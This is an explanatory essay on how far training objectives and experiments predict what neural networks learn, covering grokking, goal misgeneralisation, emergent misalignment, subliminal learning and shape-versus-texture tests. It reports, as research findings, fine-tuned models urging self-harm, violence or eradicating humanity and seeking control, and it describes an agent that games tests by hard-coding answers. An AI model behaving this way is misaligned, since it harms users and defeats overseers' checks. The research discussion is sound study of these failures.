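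The email filter with two cues illustrates "volume". Suppose a single neuron adds w1 if the email asks for a password and w2 if it contains a link, and flags the email as phishing if the total exceeds a threshold t. If we draw w1 and w2 uniformly from −1 to 1 and t uniformly from 0 to 1, and keep the draws that fit the training emails, the password rule, the link rule and the either-cue rule each take up 2/7 of the remaining volume, and the both-cues rule takes up 1/7. The architecture alone makes the both-cues rule half as likely as each of the others, even though all four fit the training emails perfectly. But the password rule and the link rule have the same volume, because nothing in the neuron distinguishes one cue from the other, and they are equally simple. So neither simplicity nor volume gives any reason to expect the rule that the designers wanted.

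Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, have now proved a version of the volume claim. They consider a network with W neurons in each of D layers, whose weights someone draws at random from all those that fit n training examples. If a much smaller network, with w neurons in each of d layers, could also explain the data, then with high probability the share of new inputs that the large network gets wrong is at most about

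w × d × W × D / n

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The reason is that a large network can reproduce a small one in an enormous number of ways. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 2, the product on top is 200,000, though the large network has about nine million weights. The omitted factors would raise that figure, but the size of the simple explanation clearly matters as well as the size of the network.

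The volume claim holds better in some settings than in others. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* examines matrix factorisation, a standard theoretical test case where a model fills in a table of numbers by multiplying smaller tables together. It proves that guess and check generalises worse as the model gets wider, and that gradient descent does better in wide models. Guess and check improves as the model gets deeper. The width result is consistent with Madhow and Wang, whose bound also weakens as W grows, but it means that the optimiser can matter even in a simple setting.

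These explanations are largely compatible. Simple functions may take up most of the volume, and gradient descent may add its own bias. The evidence that good generalisation doesn't require gradient descent seems fairly strong for small datasets, but it is much weaker for networks the size of current language models, where nobody can run guess and check. Madhow and Wang's result also concerns only new inputs drawn from the training distribution, so it does not cover the newsletter with a link, which that distribution did not contain.

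A guarantee of good average performance does not identify the learned function either. Wilson describes mode connectivity, a phenomenon in which a path of near-zero training loss through the space of weights often connects two separately trained networks. Networks at different points on the path make different predictions on test inputs, and a training run can stop anywhere in such a region.

### Grokking

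The point at which training stops can affect the learned function as much as the point at which it starts. Power and colleagues trained a transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Its training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only near step 1,000,000. They named this late jump grokking. Stopping at step 10,000 would have produced a network with almost the same training accuracy as the final one, but it would have memorised its half of the table instead of learning to divide.

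The delay is longest when data are scarce. In another task, when the network had 25% to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other adjustments Power and colleagues tried. For some formulas, the network did not generalise within the steps allowed, even with 95% of the table.

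*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes grokking to the overall size of the weights. Plotted against that size, training loss is L-shaped, staying low once the weights are large enough, while test loss is U-shaped, staying low only within a certain range. A network can therefore fit the training data with weights that are too large and improve on the test only as they shrink. Guided by this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic tables, which is good evidence that weight size is a real cause.

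Grokking may have more than one cause. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks, and suggested that it may occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. Researchers have identified the algorithm that some networks use after they grok, but knowing the algorithm isn't enough to predict when a network will grok.

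### Is some opacity irreducible?

Stein and Raidl argue that surprises like grokking are inherent to training. They treat training as a dynamical system, one whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule. The state is the set of weights, the rule is the update step, and the training data are the environment. They base their argument on three properties that this system shares with complex systems in nature, such as animal populations.

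First, training is sensitive to how it starts. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with a formula from population biology, in which each value x is followed by 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.51 gives 0.530 after ten rounds, while 0.52 gives 0.996. For neural networks, they cite experiments in which changing only the spread of the random starting weights determined whether a network learned, or changed the test error by up to 12%. Experts cannot foresee such effects, so they lack what Stein and Raidl call "pragmatic understanding".

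Stein and Raidl's second premise is that training involves feedback. Each weight's update depends on the current values of all the other weights, and its new value then affects their next updates. In natural systems, feedback of this kind often rules out a formula for the whole process. Stein and Raidl suggest that it may do so here, and that researchers therefore have to rely on repeated experiments and statistics. These methods have their own problems, such as experiments set up to favour the expected result and statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold.

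The last premise is that the learned function is sensitive to the training data. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on easy shapes (squares, circles and equilateral triangles) before harder ones (rectangles, ellipses and other triangles), and its test performance depended on when they switched. In another, an invisible change to a single training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

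Stein and Raidl argue that all of these properties are fundamental to how networks learn, so removing them would mean replacing the method. They conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible".

The premises are well supported, but they don't establish the conclusion. The two-weight model has feedback, since the slope for each weight depends on both, and it is sensitive to its data and starting weights, yet it is perfectly transparent. But it doesn't amplify small differences. Raising the first starting weight by 1 raises the answer for (1, 0) by 0.8, whatever the starting weights are. So the argument depends on how strongly real training amplifies small differences. The experiments on starting weights don't measure this directly, because they compare different recipes for choosing the weights, some of them bad. Sensitivity to a recipe can even be useful if theory predicts its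 effect, as the work on lazy and rich training does. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that describing training more coarsely might be promising.

Wilson takes nearly the opposite view of how mysterious deep learning is. He argues that its most famous puzzles, including the ability to fit random labels and still generalise on real ones, occur in much simpler models and have had explanations for decades. His example is a polynomial with powers up to x^150. Its loss includes a penalty that grows with the power:

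loss = error on the data + Σ γ^j w_j², with γ greater than 1

Here w_j is the weight on x^j. If the data lie on a line, the polynomial becomes a line, because higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses the higher powers and fits the noise perfectly. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, a preference among solutions that rules none of them out, and thinks that large networks have one too.

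He supports this with a mathematical guarantee. If a trained model compresses to C bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If a classifier is trained on a million examples and can be compressed to 5,000 bytes (40,000 bits), its true error is at most 12 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence. A network that has memorised random labels doesn't compress well, so this method gives no useful guarantee for it. Researchers used the method to show that one real image classifier with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6%.

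This explains well how such flexible models can generalise at all. But the formula needs the finished model's compressed size, so it can't be used to predict what training will produce. It also gives the password rule and the link rule the same guarantee if they compress equally well. Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks seem biased toward more compressible solutions, and he finds it not entirely clear why networks learn useful features so efficiently. His case and Stein and Raidl's conflict less than their tone suggests, because he explains why a typical trained network does well, while they ask why a particular training run went the way it did.

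### Does predicting the loss amount to predicting the function?

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic than Stein and Raidl about a theory of training, largely because their goal for it is more modest. They consider it nearly hopeless to track individual parameters in practical systems and aim instead for laws about aggregates, much as physicists can relate the pressure of a gas to its temperature without following each molecule.

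Theorists have had some success explaining sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. In the two-weight model the sharpness is always 10, and gradient descent converges only if the learning rate is below 2/10, because with larger steps it overshoots by more each time. In deep networks trained on all their data at every step, the sharpness typically rises until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, then stays near that value. Theorists can explain why it stops rising, with equations that match experiments closely, but they can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks.

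The best-known aggregate law is that test loss falls along a smooth curve called a power law as developers add data, parameters or computing power. Developers can fit the curve to small models and use it to forecast the loss of a larger one. But Simon and colleagues report that nobody can reliably derive the steepness of the curve from the data and the architecture in realistic settings.

Even a perfect forecast of the test loss would not determine which function a model learns. Suppose the test inputs for the two-weight model are all multiples of its training input, such as (2, 4) with the answer 10. Every model in the table above then has a test loss of exactly zero, but their answers for (1, 0) range from 0.012 to 3.4. Yang and Park's city models also had nearly equal losses but differed widely on the mixed examples.

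Someone deciding how much to spend on training may need only the average. To identify the learned function, a theory would have to predict averages over much narrower groups of inputs. Separate forecasts for emails with only a link and emails with only a password request would show which of the four rules the filter will learn, but someone would first have to think of those two groups.

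## How far does knowing the objective let us predict behaviour?

Knowing the objective can at least help people decide which groups of inputs to compare. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the fact that developers train language models mainly to predict the next word of Internet text, and asked which tasks should therefore be hard for such models. (Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it.) They call this approach teleological because it explains a system by the problem it developed to solve. Biologists reason the same way about Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds each year and remembers places better than a related bird that relies less on stored seeds.

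McCoy and colleagues made three predictions. A model should do better at tasks that are common in its training text than at equally complex tasks that are rare. It should also do better when the correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable. They expected these effects even in tasks with a single correct answer that a simple procedure can find, such as reversing a list of words.

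### From the loss to a forecast

The first prediction is easy to connect to the loss, since a task that is rare in the training text has little effect on the average loss. If one task appears 60 times as often as another, the same improvement per example lowers the average loss 60 times as much. McCoy and colleagues instead rely on the simpler observation that networks generally do better at tasks with more training examples.

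The second prediction uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, a language model has to find an output with a high value of

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate output, so only the other two terms affect the choice. The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well the candidate accounts for the input. The prior, P(output), measures how probable the candidate is as a piece of text, regardless of the input.

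If the task is to decode a cipher, only one sentence matches the coded message, so the likelihood should be zero for every other sentence and the prior shouldn't matter. But the prior does matter if a model has learned the cipher imperfectly and gives some wrong sentences a likelihood above zero. Suppose the correct decoding is "Well, if they don't code, so be it", and the only alternative is the same sentence with "come" in place of "code". If the model's likelihood is 10 times as high for the correct sentence, but the prior is 50 times as high for the wrong one, the model gives the correct sentence a probability of 10/60, or 17%. If the model knew the cipher better and the likelihood were 1,000 times as high for the correct sentence, that probability would be 1,000/1,050, or 95%. The effect of the prior should therefore shrink as a model gets better at the task.

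McCoy and colleagues claim only that a language model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that computes a likelihood and a prior, not that the model actually computes them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this computational-level analysis, a term from cognitive science for studying which problem a system solves rather than the steps it takes to solve it.

The third prediction is weaker because the only difficulty with an improbable input is that the model has had less training on it. An improbable output has that difficulty and also a low prior.

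### The cipher experiment

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". People use rot-13 in online forums to hide spoilers, and books on codes often mention a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it. A shift of 2 is no harder, but it has no well-known use like these.

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary news sentences at each of the 25 possible shifts. The prompt named the shift and included a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on the three shifts that are most common online (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% on all the others. A person who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 can decode a shift of 2, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

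The researchers varied the probability of the answer by replacing some words in the news sentences with unlikely ones, then shuffling the words to make the sentences even less probable. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | More probable case | Accuracy | Less probable case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Answer is a news sentence | 51% | Answer is shuffled words | 13% |
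| Reverse a list of words | Answer is a news sentence | 97% | Answer is shuffled words | 53% |
| Encode into rot-13 | Input is a news sentence | 21% | Input is shuffled words | 11% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Descending order | 80% | Ascending order | 82% |

Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. In the two sorting tasks, GPT-4's accuracy differed greatly between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but hardly at all between ascending and descending order. If sorting backwards were simply harder, GPT-4 should also have been less accurate at sorting numbers in descending order.

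The theory also predicted particular wrong answers. When the researchers encoded sentences containing one odd word, both models produced the likelier word more often than the correct one. Given a coded version of "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 returned "own". With shifts it had barely learned, GPT-4 sometimes ignored the message and produced a famous quotation, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Bayes' rule predicts this when the likelihood carries almost no information, because the answer then depends almost entirely on the prior.

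In one exception to the forecast, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, which is by far the most common shift in the public collection of web text that the researchers searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents, which may well be right. The objective implies that frequency will matter, but forecasting which shifts GPT-4 will handle best also requires finding out which ones are frequent in its training text.

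In 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues extended the study to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. They again found that probability affected accuracy in the ways they had predicted.

### Models that train on reasoning

OpenAI's o1 was an obvious test for this approach because next-word prediction was not its only objective. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning (training with a reward) to make it solve problems by writing out intermediate steps. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of o1 some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

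o1 did much better than the older models on rare tasks. For example, it scored 99.9% at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, where GPT-4 had scored 3%. But its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. On the shift cipher, it rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

The frequency of the task mattered less, and at first seemed not to matter at all. The researchers suspected that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse order. With less probable messages, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. It also produced far more tokens before answering for second-letter acronyms than for ordinary ones, though it got nearly all of both right.

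McCoy and colleagues consider these results consistent with their approach, since reasoning training should improve performance on such tasks and next-word prediction should still have some effect. The explanation is reasonable, but almost any result from o1 would have fit it. Before giving their results, McCoy and colleagues had said that o1 might be less susceptible to these effects because of its new objective, or might still show them because of the old one. Nobody can derive the size of the remaining effect from the two objectives without knowing how much each kind of training contributes.

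Some of the old failures have nearly disappeared. In the 2023 paper, for example, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered "30" when there were 29, a less common number. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six newer models answered 80.3% of letter-counting questions correctly with reasoning turned off and 99.3% with it set to high. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. These results show that a model's errors on such an easy task can no longer reveal much, although the test wasn't designed to measure sensitivity to probability. A fair retest would need harder tasks or a comparison of how many tokens a model uses.

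### The agent that ran past the coin

Predicting behaviour from the objective works less well when two different behaviours would succeed equally well in training. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it, giving a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

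Someone who knew only the reward would predict that the trained agent goes to the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them as though it had learned from a different reward.

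The reward was underspecified rather than wrong, because running right and seeking the coin earned the same amount on every training level. The agent missed the coin slightly less often than a player who couldn't see it would have, so saying that it "ignores the coin" may be slightly too strong.

"Runs to the right" was a guess about the learned function, and "runs to the wall" also fitted the behaviour. To test which was right, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "runs to the right".

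Their training method also produced a second output, called the critic, which estimates the reward still to come. Its estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, and a coin in view made no discernible difference. The critic and the part that chose the moves learned from the same rewards on the same levels, but they generalised differently, and neither depended on the coin as the designers intended.

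Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training levels must be varied enough to teach general skills, and some substitute for the intended goal must match it in training but not later. These conditions are a useful warning, but they apply to almost any complex task, and the researchers say they are not sufficient. When both hold, the outcome depends on the network's inductive bias. The researchers expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often.

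That expectation fits another of their games, in which an agent needed keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening chests. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of the keys.

The idea that networks learn the simpler cue is less helpful for a third game, in which an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Following colour and following shape had earned the same reward in training, and it isn't obvious which is simpler for a network that receives pixels. Unless researchers can measure simplicity before training, they can always say afterwards that whichever cue the agent learned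 was the simpler one.

The objective is a better guide to behaviour when the training data distinguish between the candidate goals. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place on just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found it was enough to scatter the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level. But in a similar maze game, where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on the location until they spread the cheese over quite a large region. More variety predictably helped, but the researchers had to train agents to find out how much each game needed.

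The learning method can also change the result. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then continued learning on the altered levels without any reward. The paper reports that the agent generalised to the coin.

### Emergent misalignment

In CoinRun, a careful designer could have noticed that the coin was always at the end of the level. In a more surprising case, the changed behaviour had no obvious connection to the training data.

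Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that people normally expect fine-tuning on a narrow task to change how a model does that task and little else. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an exception, which they later published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o only on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment.

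*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes two comparisons that help narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so it does not come from fine-tuning on code in general. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not produce it either when the examples framed the code as educational. This suggests that learning to write flawed code isn't enough to produce the effect, and that the apparent reason for writing it matters.

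How often a model gives such answers is hard to measure. Most studies have a second language model score each answer for alignment and coherence. Domingues and colleagues cite work showing that the measured rate changes substantially when different models score the same answers, or when researchers move the cut-off between acceptable and misaligned. Many studies also use fewer than about fifty questions, and some use fewer than ten. A model can also look misaligned when fine-tuning has only made it worse at answering.

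Domingues and colleagues built a larger test of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, and left out test items from the same subject area as the fine-tuning data. For 12 of the datasets, they also fine-tuned the models on the same prompts with harmless answers. Those models showed almost no increase in misalignment, which is good evidence that neither the test questions nor fine-tuning alone caused the misalignment seen with the original datasets.

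They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. So if we forecast that a dataset will make a model "20% misaligned", we still wouldn't know whether the model would become deceptive, abusive or dangerous. However, they trained each model on each dataset only once, so some of the differences could come from the random seed.

### Do the explanations predict new cases?

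Researchers have proposed several explanations. One is that a language model learns to produce text by many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a misaligned "persona" that also affects its other answers. Supporters point to directions in the network's internal activity that researchers can use to increase or reduce the misaligned behaviour. A second explanation is that the model generalises from the intention or context that the data imply. A third attributes the effect to the training process. In one version, a general change in behaviour is easier to learn than one limited to code.

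The second explanation accounts well for the educational comparison, where the code was insecure but the implied intention was harmless. It accounts less well for later results. Domingues and colleagues list studies that produced emergent misalignment from individually innocuous examples, such as statements of aesthetic preference and scatological answers. One could reply that such examples imply a certain kind of person, but that is closer to the persona explanation.

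The persona explanation more plausibly led to a new prediction. If it is right, facts that hint at an unpleasant character should cause the effect even when each fact is harmless, and Domingues and colleagues cite a study in which persona-implying facts did. But almost any text suggests some sort of character, so to predict the effect of a new dataset, someone would have to say before training which character it will strengthen and by how much. Finding an internal direction in a model that is already misaligned may show what produces the bad answers, but it doesn't show which data would have caused them.

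A model with two weights illustrates the idea that general changes are easier to learn. Let g be a weight that makes all the model's answers worse, and c a weight that makes only its code worse. Both start at zero, and fine-tuning on insecure code pushes the "badness" of the code to 1:

k × g + c = 1

Here k is how strongly a change in g affects the answers. The badness of answers to other questions is k × g, which the objective does not mention. If k is 1, gradient descent moves the two weights equally and stops at g = c = 0.5, so the other answers become half as bad as the code. In general, it stops where

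badness of other answers = k² / (k² + 1)

With k = 2 this is 0.8, and with k = 0.1 it is about 0.01. So the mechanism can make a narrow dataset change a model's answers broadly, without any unusual assumption about the optimiser, but it can also leave other answers almost untouched. Someone who could measure the equivalent of k in a real model before fine-tuning could predict the effect, but inferring k from the result predicts nothing, because some value of k will fit any outcome.

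So far, these explanations mostly fit cases that researchers had already found. Domingues and colleagues similarly note that the explanations make competing predictions, but that each has support from a different combination of models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against one another. In a good test, researchers would use each explanation to rank unfamiliar datasets by how much misalignment they will cause, and to predict which of the eight behaviours will increase most. Researchers have already noticed such differences after the fact. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to make harmful recommendations.

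### A trait that passes through numbers

The term "subliminal learning" comes from a 2025 paper by Alex Cloud and colleagues. They used one language model, the teacher, to generate training data for a student that started as the same model. In a typical experiment, they instruct the teacher to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They remove any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune the student on the rest. The student never receives the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before.

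The student's objective concerns only the numbers. Reading the data wouldn't help either, because a person can't find a cat in them.

The two-weight model from the previous section shows why the shared start could matter. Let the input (1, 0) stand for the question about animals and (1, 2) for the number task. Both models start with weights (0, 0). Training the teacher to answer 1 to the animal question gives it weights (1, 0), so it now also outputs 1 on the number task. Training the student to copy that output gives it weights (0.2, 0.4), and its answer to the animal question rises from 0 to 0.2. The general rule, with K as before, is

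student's change = teacher's change × K(animal, numbers)² / (K(animal, animal) × K(numbers, numbers))

The fraction's numerator contains a square and the fraction can't be negative, so a student with the same start as the teacher never moves away from the teacher's answer. A student with a different start may move away. If it starts from (−1, 2), copying the teacher's output on the number task takes it to (−1.4, 1.2), and its answer to the animal question falls from −1 to −1.4, further from the teacher's 1. This is only an analogy, since the real teacher got its trait from an instruction and not from a change in its weights. But it shows that a trait can pass through data that don't mention it, and that the starting weights can determine whether it does.

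In language models, the effect has proved more fragile than the toy model suggests. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned open models on such number lists in different ways. One was LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, with a "rank" that controls how many there are. A liking for cats passed most strongly to Qwen2.5-7B at rank 8, and a liking for eagles at rank 64. A liking for dolphins didn't pass at any rank. When the researchers trained all of the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

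The wording of the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, also strongly affected the student's behaviour. In one experiment, the teacher expressed a love of wolves, and the researchers fine-tuned the student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers to the test questions with that prompt, but in 0.9% with the prompt that called it Qwen, its normal name. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 8.9%.

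Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA and of the context during fine-tuning. Their evidence is strong for the open models they tested. It is weaker for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Either way, the experiments with different ranks show that knowing the objective isn't enough to predict behaviour. With the same numbers and the same loss, the researchers could change whether the student talked about eagles by changing only how many weights it was free to adjust.

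### What kind of forecast the objective supports

The predictions in *Embers of Autoregression* succeeded partly because they were modest. McCoy and colleagues claimed that some tasks would be harder for language models than others, not that models couldn't do them. Such a comparison needs only the direction of an effect, which can often be worked out from the objective and the training data together. They could expect GPT-4 to do worse with a shift of 2 than with a shift of 3, but they could not derive the accuracies of 2% and 76%, or work out which two of the hundred sentences it would get right.

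Designers can also use the objective to look for problems before training, if they notice that two cues earn the same reward, as the coin and the right-hand end of the level did. But for the model trained on insecure code, the objective left open how it would answer any question that wasn't about code, and gave designers no particular reason to check questions about making money.

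## What can controlled behavioural experiments show?

The email filter with two cues could have learned any of four rules, and neither its training data nor an ordinary held-out test shows which. Running it on two more emails would identify the rule. One is a newsletter with a link, and the other is a scam that asks for a password but has no link. Each rule gives a different pair of answers, so there is no need to inspect the filter's weights. The link rule, for instance, flags the newsletter and passes the scam. In a controlled behavioural experiment, the experimenter likewise states rival hypotheses about the learned function, builds inputs for which they predict different outputs, and runs the system on those inputs. HANS, the test that revealed the differences between the 100 BERTs, used this method to distinguish reliance on grammar from reliance on word matching.

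Real emails differ in more than two ways. If the filter flags the newsletter, the cause could be the link, the length or the cheerful tone. In a better experiment, the experimenter adds a link to a copy of one harmless email. The link also makes the copy longer, so the experimenter adds a control, a second copy with an extra line of the same length but no link. If the filter flags only the copy with the link, length isn't the reason. The experimenter repeats this with many emails, because a link might matter only in short messages, and because some systems give different outputs for the same input.

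Nvidia's engineers used controls like these on PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images (Taylor and Taylor, 2020, *Artificial cognition*). They first found that activity in the network's higher layers correlated with certain features of the image, mostly contours on the ground. To check whether those features affected the steering, they moved only the features' pixels, only the other pixels, or the whole image. Moving the features changed the steering about as much as moving the whole image did, while moving the other pixels had little effect. If the correlation had been a coincidence, moving the features would have had no more effect than moving the rest of the image.

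### Three programmes for studying machines from outside

"Machine behaviour" (Rahwan and colleagues, 2019) argued that researchers should study AI systems partly as biologists study animals. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) summarises this as the idea that intelligent systems are entities whose actions people can observe, measure and explain. Rahwan and colleagues adapted four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked about any animal behaviour: what it is for, what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, and how it evolved. For a machine, development includes the effects of its training data, and evolution includes the market forces that favoured one type of algorithm over another.

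Taylor and Taylor's "artificial cognition" is a narrower programme within this one. Psychologists have inferred mental processes from behaviour since at least 1868, when Franciscus Donders used response times to separate stages of perception and decision. Taylor and Taylor want to apply the same methods to neural networks. They recommend four steps: document a behaviour, infer its cause by trying to rule out alternatives, find the conditions under which it stops, and change the machine in a way that should change the behaviour if the explanation is right.

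They distinguish this from benchmarking, which ranks systems by their scores on a standard task. A new model may beat an old one for reasons unrelated to its designer's latest idea, so a higher score doesn't confirm that the idea works. They also want researchers to state their hypotheses in advance, because people easily accept explanations after the fact. In one example, they gave an image classifier a picture of a pug wrapped in a blanket. Its best guess was "bath towel" and its fourth was "three-toed sloth". LIME, the explanation method that fits a simple formula around one case, highlighted exactly the same parts for both. Someone who saw only the explanation for "bath towel" would probably have found it convincing.

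The most recent of the three programmes concerns agents, which take a series of actions instead of giving a single answer. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that success rates hide how an agent succeeds. For example, if the measure of success is that a repaired program passes its tests, an agent that writes in the expected answers for those particular tests scores as well as one that fixes the bug. They express the problem in terms of identification. Let M be the score and φ the property of interest, such as the agent's strategy. If agents A and B have

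M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B)

then the score does not identify the strategy. A behavioural test should supply a further measurement, B, that differs whenever the strategies differ.

This definition is useful, but very few tests could meet it for every possible pair of strategies. The two extra emails identify the filter's rule only because the list contains just four rules. A filter that flags any message with more than one exclamation mark might give the same two answers as the link rule. In practice, an experiment can rule out the hypotheses that someone thought of, so how much it shows depends on how good the list of hypotheses was.

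### Shape or texture?

The best-known experiment of this kind asked how image classifiers recognise objects. Many researchers had assumed that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared this with the rival hypothesis that the networks rely more on texture, such as fur or skin. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.)

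They first removed the texture by turning photographs into silhouettes and line drawings. People recognised these much better than the networks did. This result fits the texture hypothesis, but the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed only because line drawings were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore designed images in which the shape came from one object and the texture from another. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make images such as a cat with elephant skin.

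They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so an answer of "elephant" couldn't mean that the network was unable to recognise the original cat. They told the human participants that there was no right or wrong answer. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The four networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

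Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to this design on three grounds. The texture pictures also contained colour and pieces of outline, so an answer that matched "texture" might have been based on those. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave the network more texture than shape. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which might have encouraged them to go by shape.

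Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs instead of setting two against each other. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt shape, smoothed it with a filter that mostly preserves edges to reduce texture, or turned it grey. Twenty people and the networks classified the same pictures, with the people choosing from a list of names rather than icons. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that the people and networks each kept.

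| | Shape: 3×3 tiles shuffled | Shape: 6×6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (trained on images with text) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled small tiles of each image than when they smoothed the texture. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape (the contours of an object's parts) and are not inherently biased towards texture.

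The two experiments measure different things, so both results can be correct. Suppose a network adds 3 points to a category if the texture matches and 2 if the shape matches. A cat with elephant skin then gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat". Only those two answers count in the conflict test, so the network always answers by texture. Now suppose the network needs 3.2 points to recognise an ordinary photograph of a cat, which normally gets 5. Smoothing that removes half the texture leaves 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 points, so the network still recognises the cat. Shuffling that removes all of the shape leaves 3 points, so it fails. The same function therefore looks biased towards texture in one experiment and dependent on shape in the other.

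In this example, the second result depends on how much of each cue the experimenter removes. If the smoothing removed all the texture, only 2 points would be left, and losing texture would hurt more than losing shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) raises this problem. A larger loss of accuracy may mean the network relies more on the cue, or only that the alteration destroyed more information about the category. The paper proposes comparing shape and texture only at settings where both alterations make the categories about equally hard to tell apart.

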